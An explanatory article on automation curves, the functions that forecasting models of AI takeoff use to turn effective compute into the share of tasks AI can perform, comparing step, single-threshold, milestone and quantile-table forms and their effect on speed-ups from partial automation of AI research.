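# Automation curves: the mathematical forms that link effective compute to the share of tasks AI can do

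## What an automation curve is and why its shape matters

An automation curve is a mathematical function that gives the share of tasks AI can perform at each level of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently the AI's algorithms use it. Forecasters use these curves in models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it. Many of these models focus on AI research and development (AI R&D), because automating that work speeds up further progress in AI.

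Automation curves draw on economics and AI forecasting. Since the late 1990s economists have modelled production as a list of tasks that pass from people to machines. AI forecasters, from Hans Moravec in the 1970s to Ajeya Cotra in 2020, tried to estimate how much computation a machine would need to match human abilities. Tom Davidson combined the two approaches in 2023 in the Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy, used the same method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarises the method as splitting R&D into many tasks, forecasting the gap in computing power between automating 20% of them and automating all of them, and using the automated share to determine how much research gets done. The method doesn't specify how automation proceeds between those points. Modellers have used steps, tables, straight lines and S-shaped curves,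 and the choice affects how much AI speeds up research before full automation.

### Tasks and thresholds

A hypothetical research team's work consists of ten tasks, each taking a tenth of the team's time. Each task has a threshold, the level of computing power at which AI can first do it. The thresholds in this table are invented and are measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) above an arbitrary starting level.

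| Task | Threshold (OOMs above start) | Automated share once AI passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program | 0.5 | 10% |
| Clean a dataset | 1 | 20% |
| Summarise the literature | 1.5 | 30% |
| Move code to a new library | 2 | 50% (with the next task) |
| Run a planned experiment | 2 | 50% (with the task above) |
| Debug a failed training run | 2.5 | 60% |
| Design an experiment | 3 | 70% |
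| Interpret an ambiguous result | 3.5 | 80% |
| Choose a research direction | 5 | 90% |
| Decide when to abandon a project | 7 | 100% |

Plotting the right-hand column against the middle one gives the automation curve. The automated share f at any level of computing power is the total weight of all tasks whose thresholds lie at or below that level. In statistical terms, the curve is the cumulative distribution of thresholds.

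The curve's slope is the density of task thresholds, so the curve is steep where many tasks need about the same amount of computing power and flat where few do. Between 1 and 3 OOMs, AI becomes able to do five more tasks, a gain of 25 percentage points per OOM. Between 3.5 and 7 OOMs, it adds two, or fewer than six points per OOM. A modeller who draws a curve is therefore making a claim, knowingly or not, about how difficulty varies across tasks.

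With ten tasks, the curve rises in steps. Most models use so many tasks that the curve looks smooth. *GATE* uses a continuum of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty, and the inverse of its curve gives each task's threshold. For example, the inverse's value at 0.7 is the computing power at which AI can do 70% of the work.

Tasks need not be weighted equally. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* weights them by their share of economic output in 2020, while other models include only the work inside an AI company. An automated share of 50% can therefore mean quite different things in two models, and comparisons that overlook this are often wrong.

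This picture depends on two simplifying assumptions. Difficulty has a single dimension, so AI reaches the tasks in the same order however its developers train it, and the list of tasks stays fixed. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own model has both limitations, since real tasks differ along several dimensions and automation may create new tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a study of automation in the American economy, avoid the second problem by defining tasks broadly. For example, they treat tilling the soil as one task even though the procedure changes when a farmer switches from working by hand to using an ox or a satellite-guided tractor.

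### Effective compute and the logarithmic axis

Developers measure the computation used to train an AI system in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. FLOP alone are a poor guide to the relative abilities of systems trained in different years, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Modellers therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a reference year, and call the product effective compute (E). A training run of 10^26 FLOP with algorithms ten times as efficient as those of the reference year has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP.

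Both factors grow exponentially. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report that the training time needed to match the basic text prediction of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. They also cite broader estimates of algorithmic progress, from 3 to 10 times a year, and an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows by a factor of 3.3 a year. If training compute keeps pace with the chips, effective compute rises by a factor of 10 to 33 each year, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

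This is why the axis is logarithmic. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so a quantity that grows by a constant factor each year moves along it at a constant speed. An ordinary axis would be nearly useless because nine of the ten tasks in the table would sit within the first 1% of its length, with the last at the far end.

Effective compute is a simplification because using a single efficiency number assumes that an algorithmic improvement is worth the same multiple at every scale. But one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite puts the yearly gain at 1.5 times for small training runs and 2.5 times for the largest.

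Using more compute to run a trained system can partly make up for a smaller training run. In *GATE*, one to two OOMs of additional running compute substitute for about one OOM of training compute, up to a limit. For example, a system trained with 10^30 FLOP can do tasks with thresholds up to 10^31 if it uses 100 times the usual running compute per task. The thresholds in that model are therefore less strict than the table suggests.

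### Compute, calendar time and output

An automation curve links the share of tasks AI can do to effective compute, not to time. Predicting when AI will reach a given share therefore requires a separate forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. How fast the share rises over time equals the slope of the curve multiplied by how fast effective compute grows, measured in the units of the curve's compute axis.

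In the ten-task example, full automation takes seven years if compute grows by 1 OOM a year and a little under five if it grows by 1.5 OOMs a year, even though the curve is the same. Some forecasters expect compute growth to slow, which would also stretch out the path. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 METR research note by Thomas Kwa, compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. (METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) An S-shaped path over the years is therefore no evidence of an S-shaped curve over compute, because a straight-line curve and an uneven supply of chips could produce it just as well.

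A curve over compute also can't represent generation time, which is how long an improved AI system takes to help produce the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth towards infinity at a finite date requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training runs can now last three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so even a very steep stretch of the curve may take a while to cross.

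The curves in takeoff models describe what AI can do, which can exceed what people use it for. Slow adoption or regulation may keep humans in jobs that AI could perform. For example, a company that uses AI for 40% of its research may already have systems that could do 60%. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction by separating "automatability" from automation.

When AI can do 90% of the tasks, output could rise by far more or far less than 90%, depending on how the tasks combine to produce it.

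### The speed-up from partial automation

Suppose the research team works 100 hours a week and finishes one project, which consists of ten tasks that take 10 hours each. If AI can do five of the tasks in almost no time, the team can spend 20 hours a week on each of the other five and finish two projects a week. If AI can do nine of them, the team can spend all 100 hours on the last task and finish ten projects a week.

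In general, L hours of human labour spread over a remaining share of 1 − f put L/(1 − f) into each task, measured against L when humans did everything. The speed-up, output with AI divided by output without it, is

speed-up = 1/(1 − f).

The speed-up is 2 at 50% automation, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, a rule for how much faster a program runs when only part of it benefits from better hardware. METR also uses it to work back from the speed-up to the automated share. A speed-up of researchers' labour between 1.33 and 2 at the start of 2026 would correspond to an automated share between 25% and 50%.

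The formula depends on three conditions: the automated tasks take almost no time, extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortfall on another, and people move freely to the remaining tasks.

If AI does its tasks only k times as fast as a person, and people have to wait for it to finish, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/k), where f is the share of tasks automated. With k at 10, the speed-up is 1.8 at 50% automation, 5.3 at 90% and 9.2 at 99%. The AI's limited speed makes little difference at first but becomes the main constraint as automation approaches 100%.

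For AI research, near-zero cost is a plausible assumption. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. The assumption looks weaker elsewhere in the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task as soon as a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to output. The gains come later, as the machine keeps improving and the worker does not. In their simulation, output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without any acceleration. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated in the past.

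### When tasks can partly replace one another

Research tasks are not as rigid as parts on an assembly line. A team with unlimited programming can run extra checks and catch errors that a careful designer would have avoided, so abundance in one task makes up a little for scarcity in another. Economists represent this with a constant-elasticity production function,

Y = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, Tᵢ is the amount of work done on task i, and ρ sets the substitutability of tasks. *GATE* allows only negative values of ρ, for which tasks are complements and a shortage of any one of them holds back the whole. The further ρ falls below zero, the more rigid the combination.

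The speed-up follows in a few lines. As the work on an automated task becomes very large, Tᵢ^ρ goes to zero because ρ is negative, and the automated tasks drop out of the sum. The remaining tasks make up a share 1 − f of the total and each receives L/(1 − f) of human labour. Output is therefore ((1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ)^(1/ρ), which simplifies to L × (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1). Before automation output was L, so

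speed-up = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1).

As ρ goes to minus infinity, the exponent goes to −1 and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. At ρ = −2, the value the AI Futures Project uses for coding, the exponent is −1.5. Jones and Tonetti's production function gives the same result in different notation when workers are equally productive at every remaining task.

Workers' ability to move between tasks can matter more than ρ. *GATE* includes an extreme case in which each worker can do only one task and leaves the workforce when AI automates it. Each remaining task then keeps its original labour, and the same algebra gives (1 − f)^(1/ρ). The table compares the cases.

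| Automated share | No substitution, people move | ρ = −2, people move | ρ = −2, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

If tasks could not substitute for one another and workers could not move between them, the speed-up would stay at 1 until AI could do the last task. Inside an AI company, free movement is the better approximation, because a programmer whose programming has been automated can usually help with experiments, though perhaps not with the hardest decisions about what to study.

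In all of these formulas, the automated share affects the speed-up only through the share of tasks that remains. Going from 98% to 99% halves the remaining share and, under Amdahl's law, doubles the speed-up, just as going from zero to 50% does. When about half the tasks are automated, one more percentage point raises the speed-up by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links", and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues on the same grounds that economic growth will not accelerate much until AI can do the vast majority of them. Two automation curves that look almost identical on a chart can therefore imply very different speed-ups if they differ in how fast the last tenth of the tasks is automated.

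The formulas break down at f = 1, where they divide by zero and give an infinite speed-up. In reality, the supply of AI labour, or something other than labour, then limits the speed-up.

### The feedback loop

AI R&D produces better AI. Automating part of it speeds up research, which improves algorithms and so raises effective compute. Higher effective compute takes AI past the thresholds for more tasks, so the share left to humans shrinks and the speed-up grows again.

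METR writes this loop down compactly. Let C be compute, S the efficiency of the algorithms and L the number of human researchers. Effective compute is C × S, the automation curve turns it into f, and algorithmic efficiency then grows at the rate

(L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(−β).

Here α measures how much extra labour helps, ζ how much extra compute for experiments helps, and β how much harder each further improvement becomes. METR's ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. At 90% automation, effective labour is ten times as large, but research runs only 1.2 to 2.2 times as fast. This is because ten times as many workers must share the same computers and get in one another's way.

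Whether the loop can keep accelerating without new chips or new staff depends on h, the percentage by which the share of tasks AI cannot yet do falls when effective compute rises by 1%. It equals the density of thresholds per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, divided by that remaining share. Under Amdahl's law, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises effective labour by h%. This raises the growth rate by α × h percent, while the increasing difficulty of research lowers it by β percent, so progress accelerates only where h is greater than β/α.

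Economists call the ratio α/β the return to research effort. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, assuming no other bottleneck appears. At those values, the remaining share has to fall by a factor of 3.4 to 6.8 for each OOM of effective compute. METR's parameters, which allow for a shortage of compute, require a steeper fall. It is sevenfold per OOM with the most favourable combination in METR's ranges, and a thousandfold with α at 0.2 and β at 0.6.

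In the ten-task example, the remaining share falls far too slowly for the loop to feed itself. Averaged from each threshold to the next, it never falls by more than a factor of about 2.3 per OOM until AI reaches the final task. Automation speeds up the team's research throughout, but any sustained acceleration has to come from more chips and more people. If the threshold for choosing a research direction drops from 5 to 3.7 OOMs and nothing else changes, the remaining share halves within a fifth of an OOM, a rate of 32-fold per OOM. For that short stretch, the loop would feed itself under any of the estimates except METR's more demanding values, even though the first and last thresholds have not moved.

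Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loop between AI progress and AI R&D without assuming a particular curve. By their rough calculation, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI scores on many benchmarks, makes AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Based on speed-ups that AI engineers report, the figure has been around 9% since coding agents launched, and it has been rising.

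## Steps: automation that arrives in blocks

A step curve is an automation curve that rises in a few jumps. The modeller sorts the tasks into blocks and gives each block j a weight wⱼ and a single threshold Tⱼ, so that AI gains the whole block at once:

f(E) = the sum of wⱼ over all blocks with Tⱼ ≤ E.

The curve is flat between thresholds. Forecasters who build a model on steps use far fewer blocks than the research team had tasks. Sometimes they use just one, and a single block may cover all of coding or all of AI research.

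### Five equal blocks

Suppose research consists of five blocks of equal weight, with thresholds 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 OOMs above today's effective compute. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up on each stretch. For the last column, suppose also that effective compute would grow by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, and that the speed-up multiplies this rate. This second assumption overstates AI's effect on growth, because faster research does not immediately produce more chips.

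| Stretch (OOMs above today) | Automated share | Speed-up | Years to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 20% | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 40% | 1.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 4 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 to 5 | 80% | 5 | 0.2 |
| Beyond 5 | 100% | unbounded | – |

Full automation takes three years, compared with five if AI gave no help along the way.

On a flat stretch, AI at 2.9 OOMs helps exactly as much as AI at 2.1 OOMs. The remaining share shrinks only at the jumps, so the feedback loop can't sustain itself between them, however favourable the returns to research are. If staff and chips stay fixed, algorithmic progress slows there, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With β at 0.6, one of the values METR considers, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency cuts the rate of improvement to a quarter.

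The last block matters most for the speed-up. The first four blocks together raise it from 1 to 5, and the fifth removes the limit altogether. The highest finite speed-up is always one divided by the weight of the last block, so a modeller sets it by deciding how much work to leave until the end. If half of the fifth block arrives at 4.5 OOMs instead of 5, research runs ten times as fast just before full automation, rather than five times. This shortens the whole path by only 18 days, because AI was already progressing quickly by then.

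The number of blocks has a larger effect on the length of the path. With n equal blocks spread evenly over the same 5 OOMs, full automation takes 5(n + 1)/(2n) years. That is 5 years for one block, 3.75 for two, 3 for five and 2.75 for ten, and it approaches 2.5 as the blocks become very small. Using fewer blocks makes the path longer here because each block is automated only when AI can do its hardest task. If each of the five blocks were instead automated as soon as AI could do its easiest task, full automation would take two years.

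### A single threshold: biological anchors

The coarsest division puts all tasks in one block. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train one "transformative" model, meaning roughly one that could make the economy grow ten times as fast, and then forecasts when developers will be able to afford that much. On the corresponding automation curve, f is 0 below that amount of compute and 1 above it.

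For the hypotheses that Cotra favoured, the threshold comes from a formula:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8.

F is the computation the model uses per second of its own experience, and P is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. H is the horizon length, roughly how many seconds of behaviour are needed to judge whether the model did well. Her central values, based on the human brain and the neural networks of the time, were about 10^16 for F and 3 × 10^14 for P. With these values, a horizon of one second gives a threshold near 10^31 FLOP. Each tenfold increase in the horizon adds one OOM, so a horizon of a year gives about 10^38.

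Cotra gave so much work the same threshold because she thought a single transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a human does. A model with that ability could learn most jobs by doing them. The single step was a simplification, though. She also thought that before that step, models with short horizons, built with techniques much like those of 2020, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of economically valuable labour, including customer service, routine coding and research assistance.

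Her results show uncertainty about the date of a single jump. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* gives them as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Plotted over time, these probabilities form a smooth rising curve that is easy to misread as gradual automation. In each simulated future, AI has either passed the threshold by 2052 or contributed nothing by then. The date of the jump marks only when developers could train such a model. The Effective Altruism Forum post *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* allows up to four more years before the model exists and changes the economy.

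With a single threshold, the date depends only on the distance to the threshold and how fast effective compute grows, so an error in either one shifts the forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, traces most of the error in Cotra's forecast to growth. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed. A gap of 12 OOMs takes about 22 years to cross at the first rate and 12 at the second.

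The single threshold also made the forecast later, because it left out the help that partly capable AI could give. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043 when Davidson replaced the threshold with a table of quantiles in 2023 and let AI speed up its own development. He changed other parts of the model too, so partial automation may not account for all ten years.

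### A ladder of milestones: AI 2027

A modeller can also use several steps and assign a speed-up to each, without calculating the share of tasks automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, did this for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They defined four milestones and estimated how much faster algorithms would improve at each one than with human researchers alone. They also estimated how long humans without AI help would need to get from each milestone to the next if training compute did not grow.

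| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 5 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | – |

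The first two milestones also require the AI to be much faster than humans and cheap enough to run in many copies. The human-only times are medians with very wide ranges. For the last gap, the 80% interval runs from 2.4 to one million years.

Although this looks like a step curve, the speed-up doesn't stay flat between milestones. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate it exponentially, so that it rises by the same percentage with each equal portion of the way. If a gap would take humans D years and the speed-up rises from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, the gap takes

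D × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁) years.

With the median values, this gives 0.40, 0.30 and 0.16 years for the three gaps, or about ten months in total. Their own simulation gave medians of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years. If the speed-up instead stayed at 5 throughout the first gap, 25 throughout the second and 250 throughout the third, the gaps would take 0.80, 0.76 and 0.38 years, or almost two years in total. Interpolation therefore cuts the total time by more than half compared with holding the speed-up constant between milestones.

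The speed-ups are rough guesses. For the superhuman coder, they assumed coding would become about 100 times as fast, then estimated how much that would speed up research as a whole. Teams could run smaller experiments, waste less computing power and concentrate it on the most important project. Multiplying these effects gave a speed-up of 5.8 times, which they lowered to 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they considered too high, so they chose 25, close to two estimates based largely on surveys of AI researchers. That implausible result is a reason to doubt the method's estimate for the coder as well.

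Only the first two milestones correspond to points on an automation curve. The superhuman coder automates one large block of research and the superhuman AI researcher automates the rest, which brings f to 1. The other two describe how far AI exceeds human ability, which an automated share can't represent. Kokotajlo and Lifland think quality matters before full automation too. In their example, an AI that can't implement experiments but is far better than humans at choosing them could more than double the pace of research, even if implementation originally took half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 2 because it includes only the time that AI saves.

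*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the group's later model, which uses one set of formulas throughout and treats milestones only as labels for points along the way. The forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later, largely because the new model gives smaller speed-ups before that point.

### Starting at full automation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, begin their main simulation when AI takes over all of AI research. They define this as the point at which AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024. They draw this speed-up from a log-uniform distribution, so each doubling within the range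 is equally likely and the median is 8.

The jump is finite, unlike the last step in the five-block example, because a fixed supply of computing power for experiments limits what extra labour can achieve. In Davidson and Houlden's economic model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a combined factor of about 15. Estimates based on surveys of researchers were 10, 21 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because earlier AI systems may already have found the easiest improvements.

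They acknowledge that the starting point is arbitrary. "Full automation" could mean anything from a tenfold increase in research labour to a 100,000-fold one. If all the extra labour came as parallel copies, the exponent of 0.3 would turn those increases into 2-fold and 32-fold speed-ups. A later starting point makes the initial jump larger and the acceleration after it shorter, because much of the acceleration has already happened before the simulation begins.

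To avoid choosing one point, Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the boost starts at 10% and rises to its full size over five years. The chance of at least three years of AI progress within a single year rose only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years' progress rose from 17% to 32%. They attribute the increase to more optimistic settings for the returns to research and for how far software can improve. They changed these settings at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the step.

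### Real jumps and convenient ones

A true step requires many tasks to need almost the same effective compute. One reason to expect this is that AI can lack a single ability that all of them require. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, because the skills may carry over or because good engineers and good scientists may differ mainly in what they know. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland argues that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and correcting one's own errors, help with a wide range of tasks. But he expects that even the transition to AI succeeding at tasks of every length "won't be fully sudden", so a shared ability is a better argument for a steep curve than for a true step.

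Steps also have a practical advantage, because a milestone can be defined in a way that people can check. A superhuman coder, for example, must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best coder, and 5% of the company's computing power must be enough to run 30 times as many copies of it as the company has researchers. A company could test its AI against that standard far more easily than it could establish that AI can do 43% of research. But even with a clear definition, forecasters still have to estimate how much compute the milestone requires. Lifland says in AXRP that people "disagree wildly" about the level of capability needed to automate coding.

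The main objection to steps is that they leave out the work of partly capable AI. This makes the date too late in a forecast of when full automation will arrive, as it did for Cotra. It makes the later acceleration too large in a simulation that starts at full automation, because earlier systems would already have used up some of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden list this among the limitations of their main results.

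Some steps exist only to make a calculation possible. Davidson and Houlden's program advances one doubling of software at a time and holds the growth rate constant within each doubling, although the underlying equation is continuous. At their median values, this overstates the length of the first doubling by less than 2%, and smaller steps would reduce the error further. In the five-block example, using a smooth curve instead shortens the time from 3 years to 2.5, or by 17%. That difference is an error caused by coarse steps if the tasks are spread evenly over the 5 OOMs, but if they come in five clusters, 3 years is the correct answer.

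## A table of quantiles: Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

To account for the work of AI that can do only some tasks, a forecaster needs to know how much effective compute each task requires, and nobody has measured this. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and the amount needed to train AI that can do all of them. He then used a formula to fill in the rest of the automation curve. He called the ratio of the two amounts the effective FLOP gap, and later models, including *GATE*, also use it.

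Davidson's best guess is that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, in line with Cotra's work on biological anchors. His best guess for the gap in compute between 20% and full automation is a factor of 10,000 (4 OOMs), which puts 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success such as self-driving cars could bring AI to 5% of tasks, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. A task counts only if AI can "readily" do it, meaning that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made that a priority. The thresholds therefore depend on how easy AI is to adopt as well as on what it can do in principle.

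### From two numbers to a curve

Let "top" be the compute needed for full automation, and let u be the seventh root of the gap. With a gap of 4 OOMs, u is about 3.7, or 0.57 OOMs. The model divides top by six different powers of u to get six points on the curve.

| Automated share | Threshold | Default value (FLOP) | Slope up to the next row (percentage points per OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | top/u^10.5 | 10^30 | 8.8 |
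| 5% | top/u^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 8.8 |
| 10% | top/u^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% | top/u^7 | 10^32 | 17.5 |
| 50% | top/u^4 | 10^33.7 | 21.9 |
| 100% | top | 10^36 | – |

Between these points the model, which has dozens of tasks, interpolates linearly on the logarithm of compute, so the curve consists of straight segments.

The curve gets steeper as it rises, so the thresholds are not log-uniform. The first tenth of the tasks takes 1.1 OOMs to automate and the last tenth takes less than half an OOM. Once AI can do half the work, it gains the other half at a constant rate, with no slowdown for the last few tasks. This is optimistic, because each further percentage point adds most to the speed-up near the end.

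Changing the gap stretches or compresses the whole curve proportionally. Doubling the gap to 8 OOMs would halve every slope in the table. The curve's width, from the easiest task to the hardest, is always 1.5 times the gap.

### Reasons for the spacing

Davidson explains the curve's shape in his full-length *Takeoff speeds report*. He expected each OOM to unlock more tasks than the one before, because recent OOMs had unlocked very few. Annual revenue from AI was then between $10 billion and $100 billion, while doing 1% of the world's cognitive work would have been worth about $500 billion. This is a good argument for a shallow start, but it doesn't explain why the slope would keep rising beyond 50%.

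The second reason concerns the tail below 20%, which he made half as wide as the gap, though his best guess was that going from about 1% to 20% takes at least as much additional compute as going from 20% to 100%. A tail as wide as the gap conflicts with the evidence when full automation is fairly easy. If full automation took 10^30 FLOP and the gap were 4 OOMs, AI would reach 1% at about 10^22 FLOP. Developers had already done training runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so AI should have been earning far more than it was. The narrower tail reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, since the formula would still put AI at about 4% in that example.

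The tail affects the results because it limits how wide the gap can be. Davidson says that if full automation takes 10^36 FLOP, the gap must be under 7.5 OOMs. The distance from 3 × 10^24 to 10^36 is 11.5 OOMs, and dividing that by 1.5 gives 7.7, close to his figure. If the tail were as wide as he thought it was, the limit would be about 5.8. In his simulations, he redrew any set of parameters that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks or more than 5% of R&D tasks, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. A wider tail would have excluded more of the wide gaps and made takeoff look even faster.

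Davidson did not test other shapes, though he suggested trying a log-normal distribution. He suspected that the size of the gap mattered most.

### How wide is the gap?

Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible, and he reaches his central guess of 4 by weighing several kinds of indirect evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from language models. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from being able to do 20% of tasks to all of them, a total increase of about 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in training compute. Projections also suggest that language models will solve some benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less compute than others. Real jobs vary more than benchmarks do, so the 4-OOM figure is probably too low.

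Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson "heroically" extrapolates this to 120 more points for a brain ten times as large. A neural network ten times as large needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. But as Davidson concedes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, this comparison completely ignores that an AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

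Partly automating a job is awkward because its tasks depend on one another and firms usually need years to reorganise. AI good enough to take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation may therefore be nearly good enough to take over all of it, so the gap would be small. But if AI can learn the first 20% from exercises lasting seconds and needs exercises lasting a month for the rest, the gap exceeds 5 OOMs.

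A reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to averaging these figures. The reviewer argues that differences between people or between benchmarks cover only part of the range of economic tasks, so each figure is a lower bound, and the sensible way to combine lower bounds is to take the highest. The reviewer also says the bounds may be cumulative. If language tasks span 4 OOMs, tasks that AI learns by trial and error span another 4, and learning by trial and error requires a further 4, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than 8 OOMs apart.

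The reviewer is right about the averaging. But the 8 OOMs are measured from the easiest useful task, while Davidson's gap starts when AI can do 20% of tasks. On his curve, a total width of 8 OOMs corresponds to a gap of 5.3 OOMs, which is well inside his range.

### The curve inside the model

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can run the model with their own values. At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying algorithmic efficiency, computation per dollar and the money spent on the run. The automation curve converts that effective compute into the share of tasks automated, which the model uses in its feedback loop.

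A similar table covers the compute needed to run the AI, because AI can only take over a task if there are enough chips to replace everyone doing it. Davidson found that this requirement rarely holds automation back. He also set somewhat lower thresholds for hardware and software research than for the rest of the economy, so by the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may be able to do 40% of those in R&D.

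Tasks substitute for one another more easily in Davidson's model than in the AI Futures Project's model of coding. Davidson sets ρ to −0.5, so with unlimited AI labour the speed-up is 1/(1 − f)^3, or 8 when half the tasks are automated (f = 0.5). If AI's output on each automated task only matches people's output on each remaining task, Amdahl's law applies.

By a rough calculation using the growth assumptions of the five-block example, AI crosses the 4 OOMs from 20% to 100% of tasks in 1.7 years, 2.4 times as fast as it would without its own help. This factor is the same for a gap of any size, because a wider gap only stretches the curve. Davidson's simulations, which include chips, investment and diminishing returns, give an overall factor of about 2.5. In his central scenario, takeoff lasts 5 years with automation and 14 without it.

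The rising slope also determines when the feedback loop could sustain itself on software alone. Under Amdahl's law and the returns to research that Chan and colleagues cite, it could do so only once AI can do between 82% and 89% of the tasks, in the last 0.5 to 0.8 OOMs. With Davidson's ρ and unlimited AI labour, the threshold falls to between 50% and 66%. The substitutability of tasks affects this threshold far more than a modest change to the curve would.

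Across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, the median time from 20% to 100% is 2.9 years, and four in five runs take between 0.8 and 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years.

### The wake-up anomaly

The model assumes that investors "wake up" to AI when it can readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, spending on research and chips grows faster, and the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. The date when AI reaches 6% therefore matters a great deal, and a critic who read the code found that this date can move in the wrong direction.

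Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks are harder than expected, perhaps because they require enormous amounts of trial-and-error training, but learns nothing new about the easy ones. The natural way to enter this in the model is to raise top from 10^36 to 10^39 and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, which leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32. This change makes investors wake up about 2.5 years earlier.

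This follows from the formula, because a wider gap stretches the curve in both directions around the fixed 20% point, making tasks above it harder to automate and tasks below it easier. Each OOM added to the gap lowers the 6% threshold by a third of an OOM, so adding three lowers it from 10^30.7 to 10^29.7.

The wake-up date can wrongly move earlier even when a forecaster raises the compute requirements for both 20% and full automation. The critic started from Kokotajlo's settings, a full-automation requirement of 3 × 10^29 and a gap of 100, and changed them to 10^33 and 100,000. With these changes, 20% automation requires about three times as much compute and full automation more than 3,000 times as much, yet wake-up still comes earlier.

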